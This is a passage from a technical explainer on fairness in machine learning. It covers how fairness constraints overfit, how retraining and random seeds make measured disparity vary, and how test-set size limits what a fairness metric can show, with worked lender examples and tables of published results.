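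Using a randomised classifier does not weaken the bound. Its selection rate is a weighted average of the rates of the models it draws from, so if each of those rates is wrong by at most t, the average is too. Agarwal and co-workers also derive generalisation guarantees for demographic parity and equalised odds. But bounds of this type are usually too loose to be useful for large neural networks, because the networks can fit almost any set of labels.

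### Models that make no training errors

A model that makes no errors on its training data satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds on that data, regardless of how it treats people outside it. A constraint on either measure then has no effect in training. In the lender's example, a demographic parity limit of 0.05 would still force such a model to change some decisions.

In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022), Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues tested MinDiff on neural networks large enough to memorise their training data. MinDiff is a method in the TensorFlow software library that aims for equal opportunity. It adds a penalty to the training loss, weighted by λ, for any difference between the two groups' score distributions among people whose true outcome is positive. It sets no target for the size of that difference. Once a network gives all of these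 people a score near 1, the distributions coincide, and the penalty and its gradient disappear.

One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the groups. Blond people make up 15 per cent of the dataset, and only 6 per cent of them are men. The researchers varied the width of the network, which could fit the training data without error once the width reached about 11. The table gives averages over ten runs, and disparity is the difference in true positive rates between the two groups.

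| Width | Fits all training data | Test error, no penalty | Test error, λ = 1.5 | Test disparity, no penalty | Test disparity, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 9 | No | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 13 | Yes | 5.5% | 5.7% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 64 | Yes | 5.0% | 5.4% | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The penalty made a clear difference only in the smallest network. In overparameterised networks, which have more capacity than they need to fit the data, the training loss and training disparity both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, but the test disparity was above 0.4. With roughly 180 blond men in the test set, the standard error of their true positive rate is at most 0.04, so measurement error can explain only a small part of the gap between training and test disparity, and almost all of it is due to overfitting. Veldanda and colleagues expect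 other in-processing methods to fail in the same way when the fairness measure depends on the classifier's errors.

The remedy they tried was to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly. Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data starts to rise. Weight decay penalises large parameters. Flooding reverses the direction of training whenever the loss falls below a chosen level, which keeps some errors in the training data for the penalty to act on. (Another option is to compute the penalty on held-out data, where the network still makes errors.)

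The researchers compared these options by giving each group its own decision threshold, chosen to keep the disparity at or below 0.10, and measuring the resulting test error. For the widest network on CelebA, the error was 6.1 per cent with MinDiff alone and 4.7 per cent with either early stopping or flooding. The smallest network's best result was 5.8 per cent, so with either remedy the widest network was again more accurate than the smallest. The best remedy depended on the data. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background serves as the group, early stopping and weight decay worked well but flooding helped little. The results of early stopping also depended on which loss was used to decide when to stop. On CelebA, the error was 4.7 per cent with the ordinary validation loss and 6.8 per cent with a total that included the fairness penalty.

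### Constraining the model between the groups

Overfitting can also affect demographic parity, although a model cannot satisfy it simply by fitting the labels. A common penalty, gap regularisation, adds the difference between the groups' average outputs to the training loss. As with the covariance constraint, a flexible model can reduce this difference by adjusting its outputs for people in the training data while barely changing them for similar people outside it.

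Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, tried to prevent this overfitting by also constraining the model at points between the groups. They blend the features of one person from each group in proportions t and 1 − t, so the blends form a path from one group to the other as t goes from 0 to 1. Let μ(t) be the model's average output at each point on the path. Gap regularisation penalises only the difference between the ends, |μ(1) − μ(0)|, while Fair Mixup penalises the total movement along the path, ∫|μ′(t)|dt.

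Suppose the average output starts at 0.40, rises to 0.60 in the middle of the path and ends at 0.42. The difference between the ends is 0.02, but the total movement is 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38. The total movement is never smaller than the difference, so reducing the total also limits the disparity in average outputs. Penalizing the total is stricter and leaves the model fewer ways to achieve a low disparity by making small adjustments near the training records. An average of two photographs may not look like a real face, so for images and text, researchers can blend a network's internal representations instead.

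The Fair Mixup results on the Adult dataset show overfitting directly. On the training data, gap regularisation gave a better trade-off between precision and disparity than Fair Mixup, as expected of a method that minimises the disparity itself. On test data, however, Fair Mixup was consistently better for demographic parity and slightly better for equalised odds. It also did better on CelebA and on a dataset of online comments.

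These comparisons use average outputs, which can be equal even when the selection rates are far apart, as in the eight-person example. Chuang and Mroueh therefore repeated the Adult test using actual decisions and averaged the results over nine thresholds. Fair Mixup still performed better on demographic parity, but the two methods performed similarly on equalised odds.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) later reported less favourable results for Fair Mixup, judging it by multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes within many overlapping groups. Training on blended examples helped, but balancing the data by group and penalising unfairness each made the results worse. Ordinary mixup, which blends examples without a fairness penalty, consistently improved multicalibration. A model can have good multicalibration and still have a large disparity,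 so these results do not contradict the earlier ones. They suggest, however, that some of Fair Mixup's benefit comes from the blending alone.

### Measuring overfitting by information

Classical bounds depend on every model that the procedure could have chosen. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, instead ask how much the chosen model depends on its training data. For a model w with outputs f(x) between 0 and 1, they measure demographic parity on a sample S as:

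L(w, S) = |Σ f(x) over group 0 / (n₀ + 2) − Σ f(x) over group 1 / (n₁ + 2)|.

The added 2s prevent division by zero. The researchers define a model's "population risk" as the average of L over fresh samples of the same size as the training set. Their fairness generalisation error is the expected population risk minus the expected value of L on the training data.

Laakom and co-workers' definition of generalisation error includes some measurement error, so it differs from population disparity minus training disparity. L is an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction count as positive, and even a perfectly fair model has a population risk above zero. For example, a model that approves exactly half of each group in the population would have an average L of about 0.025 in samples with 500 people per group. If training had reduced its training disparity to zero, its generalisation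 error would be about 0.025, although its population disparity was also zero.

The researchers trained neural networks on increasing numbers of COMPAS records, with gender as the protected characteristic. They compared ordinary training with three fairness penalties. All four methods had a noticeable generalisation error, especially when there were few training records. Some penalties reduced it slightly, while others increased it, sometimes to twice that of ordinary training. A model with a larger error can still be fairer. If a penalty lowered the training disparity from 0.10 to 0.02 and the test disparity from 0.12 to 0.06, the difference between training and test disparity would double even though the test disparity halved.

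To explain the error, Laakom and colleagues derive a bound from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In its simplest form, the bound is:

generalisation error ≤ √((n/2) × E[(1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))²] × I).

Here I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and group memberships in the training data. It would be zero if the procedure returned the same model whatever the data, and it grows as the model reveals more about the particular people in the training set. The expression in round brackets depends on the balance between the groups. With 1,000 training records and I = 1, the bound takes these values:

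| Group sizes | 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| 900 and 100 | 0.0109 | 0.24 |

With a 90/10 split, the lender would need about 7,700 records to get the same bound as with 1,000 balanced records. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome, which in the lender's table is the 40 people in group 1 who repaid. The researchers measure equalised odds as the sum of the differences in the two error rates. With I = 1, the bound for those 300 borrowers is 0.18 for demographic parity and 0.58 for equalised odds. These figures are upper limits on the error, and unbalanced data do not always produce a larger error.

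Mutual information is hard to compute for a network with many parameters, so the researchers also derive a version of the bound that they can estimate. They arrange 2n records in n pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which record goes into the training set and which into the test set. They measure how much the difference between the model's losses reveals about the coin tosses. If it reveals nothing, the model treats training and test records alike and has not overfitted. On COMPAS, this bound had a strong linear relationship with the measured error across methods and sample sizes. Each point on the curves took 1,050 training runs, so the method is better suited to research than to routine checks.

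Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, prove a bound that refers to the actual population disparity. Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' shares of the population, and let κ be a limit on the mutual information between the model and the training data's features and groups. The expected absolute difference between training and population disparity is then at most:

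(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) × √((κ + ln 2) / 2n).

With κ = 1, a lender who wants this difference to be no more than 0.02 would need about 34,000 records if the groups are equal in size, and about 261,000 if the split is 90/10. The theorem comes without experiments on trained networks, so it does not show how large κ is in practice. It does show that a fair model's training disparity can still be unreliable, because the model might reveal almost nothing about people's groups and yet memorise their other features.

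The bound also applies when a developer trains a model, checks its disparity, changes a setting and trains again on the same data. The information limits for all the rounds add up. With 1,000 balanced records and κ = 1 in each round, the bound rises from 0.12 after one round to 0.29 after ten. Each round gives the developer another chance to find a model that looks fair by luck, like the additional candidates in the lender's example.

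### Balancing the groups in each batch

Laakom and co-workers based a simple change in training, called batch balancing, on the group-size term in their bound. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of records, and a random batch may contain very few members of the smaller group. Batch balancing takes half of every batch from each group.

The researchers tested this with three penalties. DiffDP is gap regularisation, HSIC penalises a general measure of statistical dependence between predictions and group, and Prejudice Remover penalises the mutual information between them. The table gives the demographic parity difference on test data without and with balancing.

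| Dataset and characteristic | Training records | DiffDP | HSIC | Prejudice Remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gender | 250 | 0.056 → 0.042 | 0.101 → 0.059 | 0.128 → 0.106 |
| COMPAS, gender | 1,000 | 0.035 → 0.009 | 0.101 → 0.022 | 0.138 → 0.125 |
| COMPAS, gender | 2,500 | 0.026 → 0.003 | 0.098 → 0.008 | 0.136 → 0.126 |
| COMPAS, race | 250 | 0.053 → 0.045 | 0.088 → 0.069 | 0.159 → 0.144 |
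| COMPAS, race | 2,500 | 0.017 → 0.005 | 0.055 → 0.016 | 0.151 → 0.142 |
| Adult, gender | 7,500 | 0.038 → 0.020 | 0.026 → 0.009 | 0.027 → 0.008 |
| Adult, gender | 20,000 | 0.038 → 0.020 | 0.026 → 0.007 | 0.026 → 0.007 |
| Adult, race | 20,000 | 0.084 → 0.063 | 0.086 → 0.018 | 0.031 → 0.006 |

Balancing lowered the disparity in every case, but by very different amounts. With HSIC and 2,500 COMPAS records, it reduced the gender disparity by a factor of 12. With Prejudice Remover on the same records, it reduced the disparity by only 7 per cent, leaving it above 0.12. With Prejudice Remover on Adult, it removed at least two-thirds of the disparity.

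These disparities were measured on test data. They are not differences between training and test data, and balancing may have lowered the training disparity as well. The results without balancing suggest it did. Overfitting should shrink as the training set grows, but the gender disparity with HSIC on COMPAS was about 0.10 at every size from 250 to 2,500 records. A disparity that more data does not reduce is more likely to come from a weak or noisy penalty than from overfitting. On Adult, the improvement for DiffDP was also almost the same at every size.

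Balanced batches do not tighten the bound, because n₀ and n₁ count the people in the whole training set, and drawing members of the smaller group more often adds no new people. But balanced batches do give the penalty a steadier estimate of the disparity in each batch, which could explain much of the improvement.

### Requiring exact parity

The complexity bound for a list of candidates applies to any target, including ε = 0. But much of the recent theory of constrained learning covers only inequality constraints, which allow a range of disparities. A model with a population disparity of 0.03 satisfies a limit of 0.05 even if its training disparity is off by 0.01. With exact parity, any error in either direction violates the constraint.

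*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extends the theory to equality constraints, which here require each group's selection rate to equal the whole population's. Rewriting the equality as an inequality, by requiring the squared difference to be at most zero, permits the same models but breaks the conditions that existing guarantees rely on. Allowing a small difference ε adds some slack but can change which model is best, and a very small ε can make the problem numerically unstable.

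Their guarantee compares the lowest loss possible under exact parity in the population with the value that the procedure computes from a sample. The two differ because the procedure replaces strict constraints with weighted penalties and because the sample is finite. The penalties add little error if the models are flexible enough, but greater flexibility increases the error from sampling. Constraints that are harder to satisfy increase the total error.

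The guarantee requires that adjusting the model can move each group's rate slightly above or below the required value, in both the population and the sample. It also assumes that the constraint changes smoothly with the model's output. Actual selection rates don't change smoothly, so for demographic parity the guarantee applies to a smooth surrogate. The guarantee concerns loss, so the lender could not infer from a small error how far apart the two groups' approval rates will be among new applicants.

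## How unstable models change the measured discrimination

Overfitting concerns the difference between a single trained model's disparity on its training data and its disparity in the population. If the learning algorithm is unstable, retraining it under slightly different conditions can produce a model with quite different disparities.

A trained model depends on which past borrowers are in its training sample. A neural network also depends on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, because the seed determines the network's initial weights and the order in which it processes the records. A logistic regression with a single best solution will reach nearly the same model from the same sample, whatever the seed.

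Instability determines how much the target-to-test gap varies from one trained model to the next, rather than adding a fourth part to the gap. A developer who trains only once sees just one of the possible gaps.

### How a few decisions can move a group's rate

Retraining mostly changes decisions for people whose scores are close to the threshold, and even a handful of these changes can matter. Suppose retraining changes the decisions for eight of the lender's 300 past borrowers, and all eight had repaid.

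| Model | Repaid and approved, group 0 | Repaid and approved, group 1 | Correct decisions | True positive rate difference | Selection rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 of 100 | 28 of 40 | 239 of 300 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Retrained, version A | 84 of 100 | 24 of 40 | 239 of 300 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Retrained, version B | 76 of 100 | 32 of 40 | 239 of 300 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

All three models are equally accurate, but only version B meets an equal opportunity limit of 0.05. Accuracy counts correct decisions across both groups, so four gains in one group cancel four losses in the other. These changes reinforce each other in the disparity, which is the difference between the two groups' rates. Four people also change the rate more in the smaller group, because they are 10 per cent of those who repaid in group 1 and 4 per cent in group 0.

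### Different training samples

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) compared four methods for reducing disparity, including the covariance constraint, with ordinary classifiers on five datasets. They ran each method on ten random splits, training on two-thirds of the records each time. The fairness results varied surprisingly from split to split, which the researchers believed nobody had reported before. On Adult, using the covariance constraint to reduce disparity by sex gave perhaps the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but the selection rate ratio had a large standard deviation. They advised researchers to report results from several splits.

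Later papers disagree about how serious the problem is. *FairPrep* (2019) reports that a direct attempt to reproduce the results failed, although experiments with default settings showed similar variability. It also criticises the original comparison for not tuning the ordinary classifiers that some of the methods relied on. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) reports generally low variance over ten random splits of Adult, and similar results on other datasets.

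Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as low. If an employer's procedure produces models whose selection rate ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.04, about three in ten models will fall below the four-fifths threshold, even though that standard deviation looks small on a chart that runs from 0 to 1. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) covers 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult, with a new model for each. A fixed limit flagged a violation for some small groups in roughly half of the splits.

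A new split changes the test set as well as the training set, so the spread across splits includes measurement error. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) uses two experiments to separate this error from the effect of retraining. The first fits a new classifier to each sample of 1,000 records, and the second trains a classifier once and measures it on repeated samples of 1,000. Only measurement error can cause the spread in the second experiment.

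Another solution is to keep the test set fixed. Huang and Vishnoi (2019) did this in *Stable and Fair Classification*, using 50 random training samples from the Adult dataset. With the covariance constraint and sex as the protected attribute, the selection rate ratio had a standard deviation of 0.041, the same figure they quote from Friedler and colleagues' experiment. Instability alone can therefore produce a spread of that size. Any two of the 50 samples shared about three-quarters of their records, so samples with no shared records would probably have produced more variation.

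### Bias, variance and noise

More training data should make a model less sensitive to who happens to be in the sample. How much this reduces disparity depends on the disparity's other causes. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide each group's average error rate into three terms. They start from two reference predictions for each person, the best possible prediction from the available features and the majority vote of models trained on different samples.

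- Noise (N) is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction.
- Bias (B) is the error from a majority vote that differs from the best possible prediction.
- Variance (V) is the effect of individual models departing from the majority vote. It counts as negative where the majority vote differs from the best prediction, because departing from the vote then helps.

With suitable weights on the noise and variance terms, the difference between two groups is:

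disparity = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The formula applies to overall error rates, false positive rates and false negative rates. It covers equal opportunity because a difference in false negative rates is the same size as the difference in true positive rates, but it does not cover demographic parity. In the following example, variance falls with the square root of the sample size.

| Term | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference | Difference with ten times the data |
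|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bias | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Error rate | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Even with unlimited data, a disparity of 0.03 would remain. To reduce it without lowering accuracy, the developer would need a model that fits both groups better, which lowers bias, or more informative features, which lower noise. More data can also widen a disparity if variance had been raising the error rate of the group with less noise and bias.

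Chen and colleagues model each group's error rate as αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training records and δ is the level at which the curve flattens out. They tested this on the Adult dataset with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and averaged the results over 50 trials. The difference in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40 per cent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. It was 0.06 with about 26,000 records, and the researchers estimate from the fitted curves that it would be about 0.04 with unlimited data. The difference in false positive rates was 0.078 with 26,000 records, and its estimated limit was 0.08. Collecting more of the same data would therefore reduce the difference in false negative rates but not the difference in false positive rates, although the researchers warn that such limits are hard to estimate.

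These models had no fairness constraint. If noise differs between the groups, no classifier can have an expected disparity of zero unless it has more bias or variance than the best possible one. A constraint therefore works partly by adding error to one group, and training has to estimate how much error to add from the same limited sample.

The formula also averages over training samples before taking the absolute value. If half the training samples gave models with a disparity of 0.08 in favour of men and the other half gave models with a disparity of 0.08 in favour of women, the expected disparity would be zero, even though every model would exceed a limit of 0.05.

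### Group error rates averaged over many models

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, found that this kind of cancellation is common. They drew 101 new training sets from each original one by sampling with replacement, trained a model on each, and tested all 101 on the same people. They repeated this for ten splits of each dataset. The datasets included COMPAS, Adult, German Credit, a Taiwanese credit dataset, three tasks based on newer census data from California, and 2017 mortgage applications from New York (244,107 records) and Texas (576,978 records). In total, they trained several million models of five types, from logistic regression to neural networks.

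For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree. If B₁ of B models give a positive prediction and B₀ a negative one, it is:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With 101 models, self-consistency is about 0.5 when the votes split almost evenly and 0.76 when they split 87 to 14. For random forests on COMPAS, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which training set the procedure happened to use.

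Individual models often had very different error rates for different groups, but most of these differences disappeared when the rates were averaged across models. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the groups' average false positive rates were 14.7 and 12.6 per cent. For random forests on the New York mortgage data, the average false negative rates of Hispanic and other applicants differed by 0.7 percentage points. Adult was one of two exceptions, with a difference of 6.3 percentage points between men and women. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, and that experiments with only a few models can produce disparities that are largely accidental.

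This conclusion depends on the setup. *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 0.24 in true positive rates for an ordinary logistic regression on COMPAS, with little variation between runs. That classifier could use race as a feature, while the models of Cooper and colleagues could not, so the two results are not directly comparable. Equal error rates also do not guarantee demographic parity. A lender that uses one model exposes its applicants to that model's disparity, regardless of the average over 101 models.

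### Random seeds and the order of the data

Neural networks can vary as much even when the data stays the same. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) kept the training and test split fixed and trained a small network 50 times in each setting. The main task was to predict high incomes from US census data, with men and women as the groups. They measured the gap between the groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate, and averaged the two.

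To find the cause of the variation, the researchers fixed the order of the training records and changed only the initial weights, then fixed the weights and changed the order. They tracked the disparity across epochs (complete passes through the training data). It rose and fell together in runs with the same data order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with only 0.04 in runs with the same initial weights but different orders. The pattern was similar for an employment task and for CelebA.

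The order of the training data matters because the most recent batches immediately affect the model. If the last few batches contain many high-earning women, the network becomes more likely to predict a high income for women. High-earning women were the smallest combination of group and outcome, and the share of them whose prediction changed during later training was almost twice that of any other combination. The network's overall performance hardly varied, but its fairness varied even when the researchers applied established methods for reducing disparity.

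Disparity changed as much between epochs of one run as it did between runs. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest that developers estimate the spread from a single run by measuring the model after each epoch, once its accuracy has settled. This takes much less computing than training many models, but it leaves out the variation from a different training sample. If a developer keeps the epoch with the lowest measured disparity out of 200, that low value will tend to reflect chance unless separate data confirm it.

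Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* that, in speech recognition, variation between seeds can exceed the uncertainty researchers usually report. They adapted a pre-trained speech model on 460 hours of recordings, using six different seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the share of words the model got wrong varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds. The 95 per cent interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

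When the researchers enlarged a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. Adapting the model on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed on most measures but did not remove it.

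However, the overall error rate varied by only 0.04 points between seeds on recordings similar to the training data. The group comparisons used recordings from other sources, and Ginjala and colleagues attribute most of the extra variation to that difference. Seeds may therefore matter less when the training and test data come from the same population. Because overall error varied so little, a routine accuracy check can also miss a model whose group error rates are unusually far apart.

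### Penalising sensitivity to the training sample

One remedy is to make the learning algorithm itself more stable. (Sample-robust training, which enforces the limit on many versions of the training data, is another.) Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty on the size of the model to an ordinary constrained problem:

minimise (1/N) Σ loss(f, i) + λ‖f‖², subject to Ω(f) ≤ 0.

Here f is the classifier, N is the number of training records, Ω is a convex fairness constraint such as the covariance constraint, and ‖f‖ measures the size of the classifier, which for a linear model means the size of its coefficients. A larger λ increases the penalty for changing the coefficients to fit a few unusual records.

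Huang and Vishnoi prove that their method is uniformly stable, meaning that replacing one training record never changes the loss on any person by more than a fixed amount, β. For their method, β = σ²κ²/(λN), where σ limits how quickly the loss changes with the score and κ limits the size of the features. The expected loss exceeds that of the best classifier within the constraint by at most σ²κ²/(λN) + λB², where B limits the size of that best classifier. Raising λ reduces the first term and increases the second, so too large a penalty reduces accuracy.

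In their Adult experiment, N was about 27,000. With λ = 0.02 and both σ and κ equal to 1, replacing one record could change anyone's loss by at most 0.002. But two of their training samples differed in about 6,800 records, and for that many replacements the bounds add up to more than 12, which is too large to be useful. The proof also applies the same fairness constraint to both training sets, but the procedure calculates the constraint from the data.

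The measured results were better than the bound. The researchers added the penalty to the covariance constraint and to two methods that penalise unfairness, those of Kamishima and co-workers and Goel and co-workers. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 0.05. A ratio of 1 means demographic parity.

| Method | Characteristic | Accuracy | Average selection rate ratio | Standard deviation of the ratio |
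|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint | Race | 0.844 → 0.838 | 0.577 → 0.761 | 0.031 → 0.012 |
| Covariance constraint | Sex | 0.844 → 0.836 | 0.331 → 0.469 | 0.041 → 0.009 |
| Kamishima | Race | 0.850 → 0.835 | 0.571 → 0.298 | 0.019 → 0.015 |
| Kamishima | Sex | 0.850 → 0.835 | 0.266 → 0.128 | 0.011 → 0.005 |
| Goel | Race | 0.849 → 0.835 | 0.558 → 0.753 | 0.020 → 0.013 |
| Goel | Sex | 0.850 → 0.839 | 0.275 → 0.234 | 0.010 → 0.008 |

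The ratio became steadier in every row, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The researchers also trained models on different samples and counted how many of the roughly 9,000 people in the test set each pair of models classified differently. For the covariance constraint and sex, the average fell from 70 people without the penalty to 25 with λ = 0.02. Without the penalty, disagreement about fewer than 1 per cent of people was enough to give the ratio a standard deviation of 0.041.

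### Voting and abstaining

A developer can combine many unstable models instead of stabilising each one. Cooper and colleagues take a majority vote of 101 models and abstain when a person's self-consistency is below 0.75, so the system predicts only when at least 87 models agree. In a second version, they replace each of the 101 models with a majority vote of several models. These majority votes agree with each other more often than single models do, so the system abstains less.

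| Dataset and groups | Rate | Difference in average rates of single models | Vote with abstention | Two-stage vote with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | False negative | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| New York mortgages, ethnicity | False negative | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| COMPAS, race | False positive | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.018 |

Voting lowered the disparity in some cases and raised it in others. Its main benefit is that the developer gets one usable system whose disparity is close to the average, instead of a single model whose disparity may be far from it.

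The figures for voting exclude everyone on whom the system abstained. On Adult, the system would have been wrong about nearly 40 per cent of these people, compared with an error rate of 17 per cent for single random forests. It also abstained more often on men. On COMPAS, a one-stage vote of random forests would abstain on almost half of the test set. Somebody still has to decide the cases left by abstention, and those decisions contribute to the disparity of the whole process.

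The models in these experiments had no fairness constraint. When models do have one, their majority vote can violate it even if each model satisfies it. Suppose each group has three people and each of three models approves one person per group, so every model satisfies demographic parity exactly. If the models all approve the same person in group 0 but each approves a different person in group 1, the majority vote approves a third of group 0 and none of group 1. A randomised classifier that picked one of the models for each decision would keep the rates equal on average, but the outcome for each person in group 1 would depend on chance.

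### Giving more weight to people near the threshold

Hu and colleagues try to leave fewer people near the threshold, where a small change in the model can reverse a decision. Many methods reduce disparity by giving everyone with the same group and outcome the same weight in training. The researchers argue that this leaves many people close to the threshold. Their method, adaptive priority reweighing, repeats three steps:

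1. It compares the number of people in each group who receive each decision with the number expected if decisions were independent of group, and adjusts the weights accordingly.
2. Within each combination of group and outcome, it gives people weights in proportion to e^(−ηφ), where φ is the distance between a person's predicted probability and the threshold, and η controls how much this distance matters.
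3. It retrains the classifier with the new weights.

In the lender's table, the classifier approves 137 of 300 people. If approval were independent of group, about 45.7 of those approvals would be in group 1, but the actual number is 37. For demographic parity, the first step would therefore multiply the weights of group 1 members who repaid by about 1.23. With η = 1.2, someone with a predicted probability of 0.9 would then get 62 per cent of the weight of someone at the threshold of 0.5.

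The table gives the equal opportunity results on Adult. An ordinary logistic regression had a test disparity of 0.091 and an accuracy of 84.5 per cent.

| Method | Training disparity | Test disparity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBatch, which adjusts the mix of groups in each batch | 0.004 | 0.022 | 83.9% |
| Label bias correction, which reweights whole subgroups | 0.000 | 0.012 | 84.4% |
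| Fair Mixup | 0.007 | 0.010 | 81.5% |
| Covariance constraint | 0.015 | 0.024 | 84.0% |
| Adaptive priority reweighing | 0.000 | 0.001 | 84.3% |

For demographic parity, the new method's disparity was also close to zero in training and 0.001 on test data, with an accuracy of 82.3 per cent. The evidence for the method is weaker under equalised odds. Its disparity was 0.009 on both training and test data, but accuracy fell to 81.5 per cent. Most of the other methods also showed little difference between training and test disparity on this measure, so there was less room for improvement.

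The equal opportunity results are less conclusive than they look. If the test set contained 30 per cent of Adult, it would include only about 530 high-earning women, and their true positive rate would have a standard error of about 0.02. Even a model with no disparity in the population would usually show a test disparity above 0.001, and chance could account for most of the differences between the methods. The small spreads between runs suggest that the researchers used the same test set each time. If so, repeating the runs would not reveal this error. They report choosing settings by cross-validation on the training data, but the test data may have influenced the choice, because their demographic parity result on a synthetic dataset, 0.0009, is also the lowest in a search over settings that they measured on test data.

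### Stable models that exceed the limit

Reducing instability narrows the range of disparities that a procedure produces, but the whole range can lie above the limit. If the limit is 0.05, an unstable procedure whose models have population disparities between 0.01 and 0.09 will sometimes meet it, while a stable one whose models have disparities between 0.078 and 0.082 never will. An algorithm that returned the same model whatever its training data would be perfectly stable, even if that model's disparity were far above the limit.

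In Huang and Vishnoi's results, adding the penalty on model size to Kamishima and co-workers' method made the selection rate ratio for sex steadier but lowered its average from 0.266 to 0.128, so the selection rates for women and men became less equal. None of the three methods reached an average ratio of 0.80 at any value of λ. The researchers did not train to that threshold, but an employer subject to the four-fifths rule would have fallen short of it with every version.

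Stability also gives only indirect protection against overfitting. Uniform stability implies that the average loss is similar in training and in the population, but a disparity depends on decisions, and a tiny change in loss can reverse the decision for someone at the threshold. Even if the training and population disparities were equal, a poor surrogate constraint could leave both above the target.

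*Fairness Theatre* (2026) documents an extreme case in an early warning system for students, where a correction changes some predictions after training. For all 20 random seeds, the false positive rate was 0.429 for people under 25 and 0.668 for those over 35. When the correction was for residency, it changed 706 predictions in every run, all of them for international students. The correction treats the smallest group in the dataset as disadvantaged, so changing the seed could not alter its direction.

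## How the size of the test set limits what a fairness metric can show

The measurement error in a fairness metric differs from one test set to the next, even when the model stays the same. A developer can work out the typical size of this error from the number of people in each group.

### The standard error of a difference in rates

The classifier is fixed and would approve a fraction r₀ of the whole population of one group and r₁ of the other. The test set contains n₀ people drawn at random from the first group and n₁ from the second.

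1. Each decision in group a counts as 1 or 0, so its variance is rₐ(1 − rₐ).
2. The group's measured rate is the average of nₐ decisions, so its variance is rₐ(1 − rₐ)/nₐ.
3. The groups contain different people, so the errors in their rates are independent and the variances add up.

The standard error of the difference is the square root of the total:

SE = √( r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀ + r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ ).

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proves that the measured difference is approximately normal in large samples, with this standard error. The formula also works for true positive rates, but n₀ and n₁ then count only the people whose true outcome is favourable.

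Suppose a lender has 2,000 test cases, 1,500 from group 0 and 500 from group 1, and a fifth of each group repaid their loans. Also suppose the model treats the groups identically in the population.

| Measure | People counted | True rate in both groups | Standard error | Average absolute disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1,500 and 500 | 0.30 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| True positive rate | 300 and 100 | 0.60 | 0.057 | 0.045 |

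The last column gives the average absolute error, which is about 0.8 times the standard error if errors are normally distributed. A model with no disparity would therefore typically show a difference of about 0.02 in selection rates and 0.05 in true positive rates.

The smaller group contributes three-quarters of the variance, so even unlimited test cases from group 0 would reduce the standard error for selection rates only from 0.024 to 0.020. The lender would need about 11,200 test cases, with the same group shares, to reduce it to 0.01. The same precision for true positive rates would take about 64,000, because those rates are calculated from only one person in five.

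The next table gives the probability that the absolute test disparity exceeds a limit of 0.05, using the same two standard errors.

| Population disparity | Selection rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

A model whose true disparity is exactly at the limit exceeds it on about half of all test sets. A larger test set makes the excess smaller, but not less frequent. This matters because constrained training tends to produce models close to the limit. When the test compares true positive rates, it is poor at separating fair models from unfair ones. A perfectly fair model fails 38 per cent of the time, and a model with a disparity of 0.08 passes 29 per cent of the time.

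### Why measured disparities are too high on average

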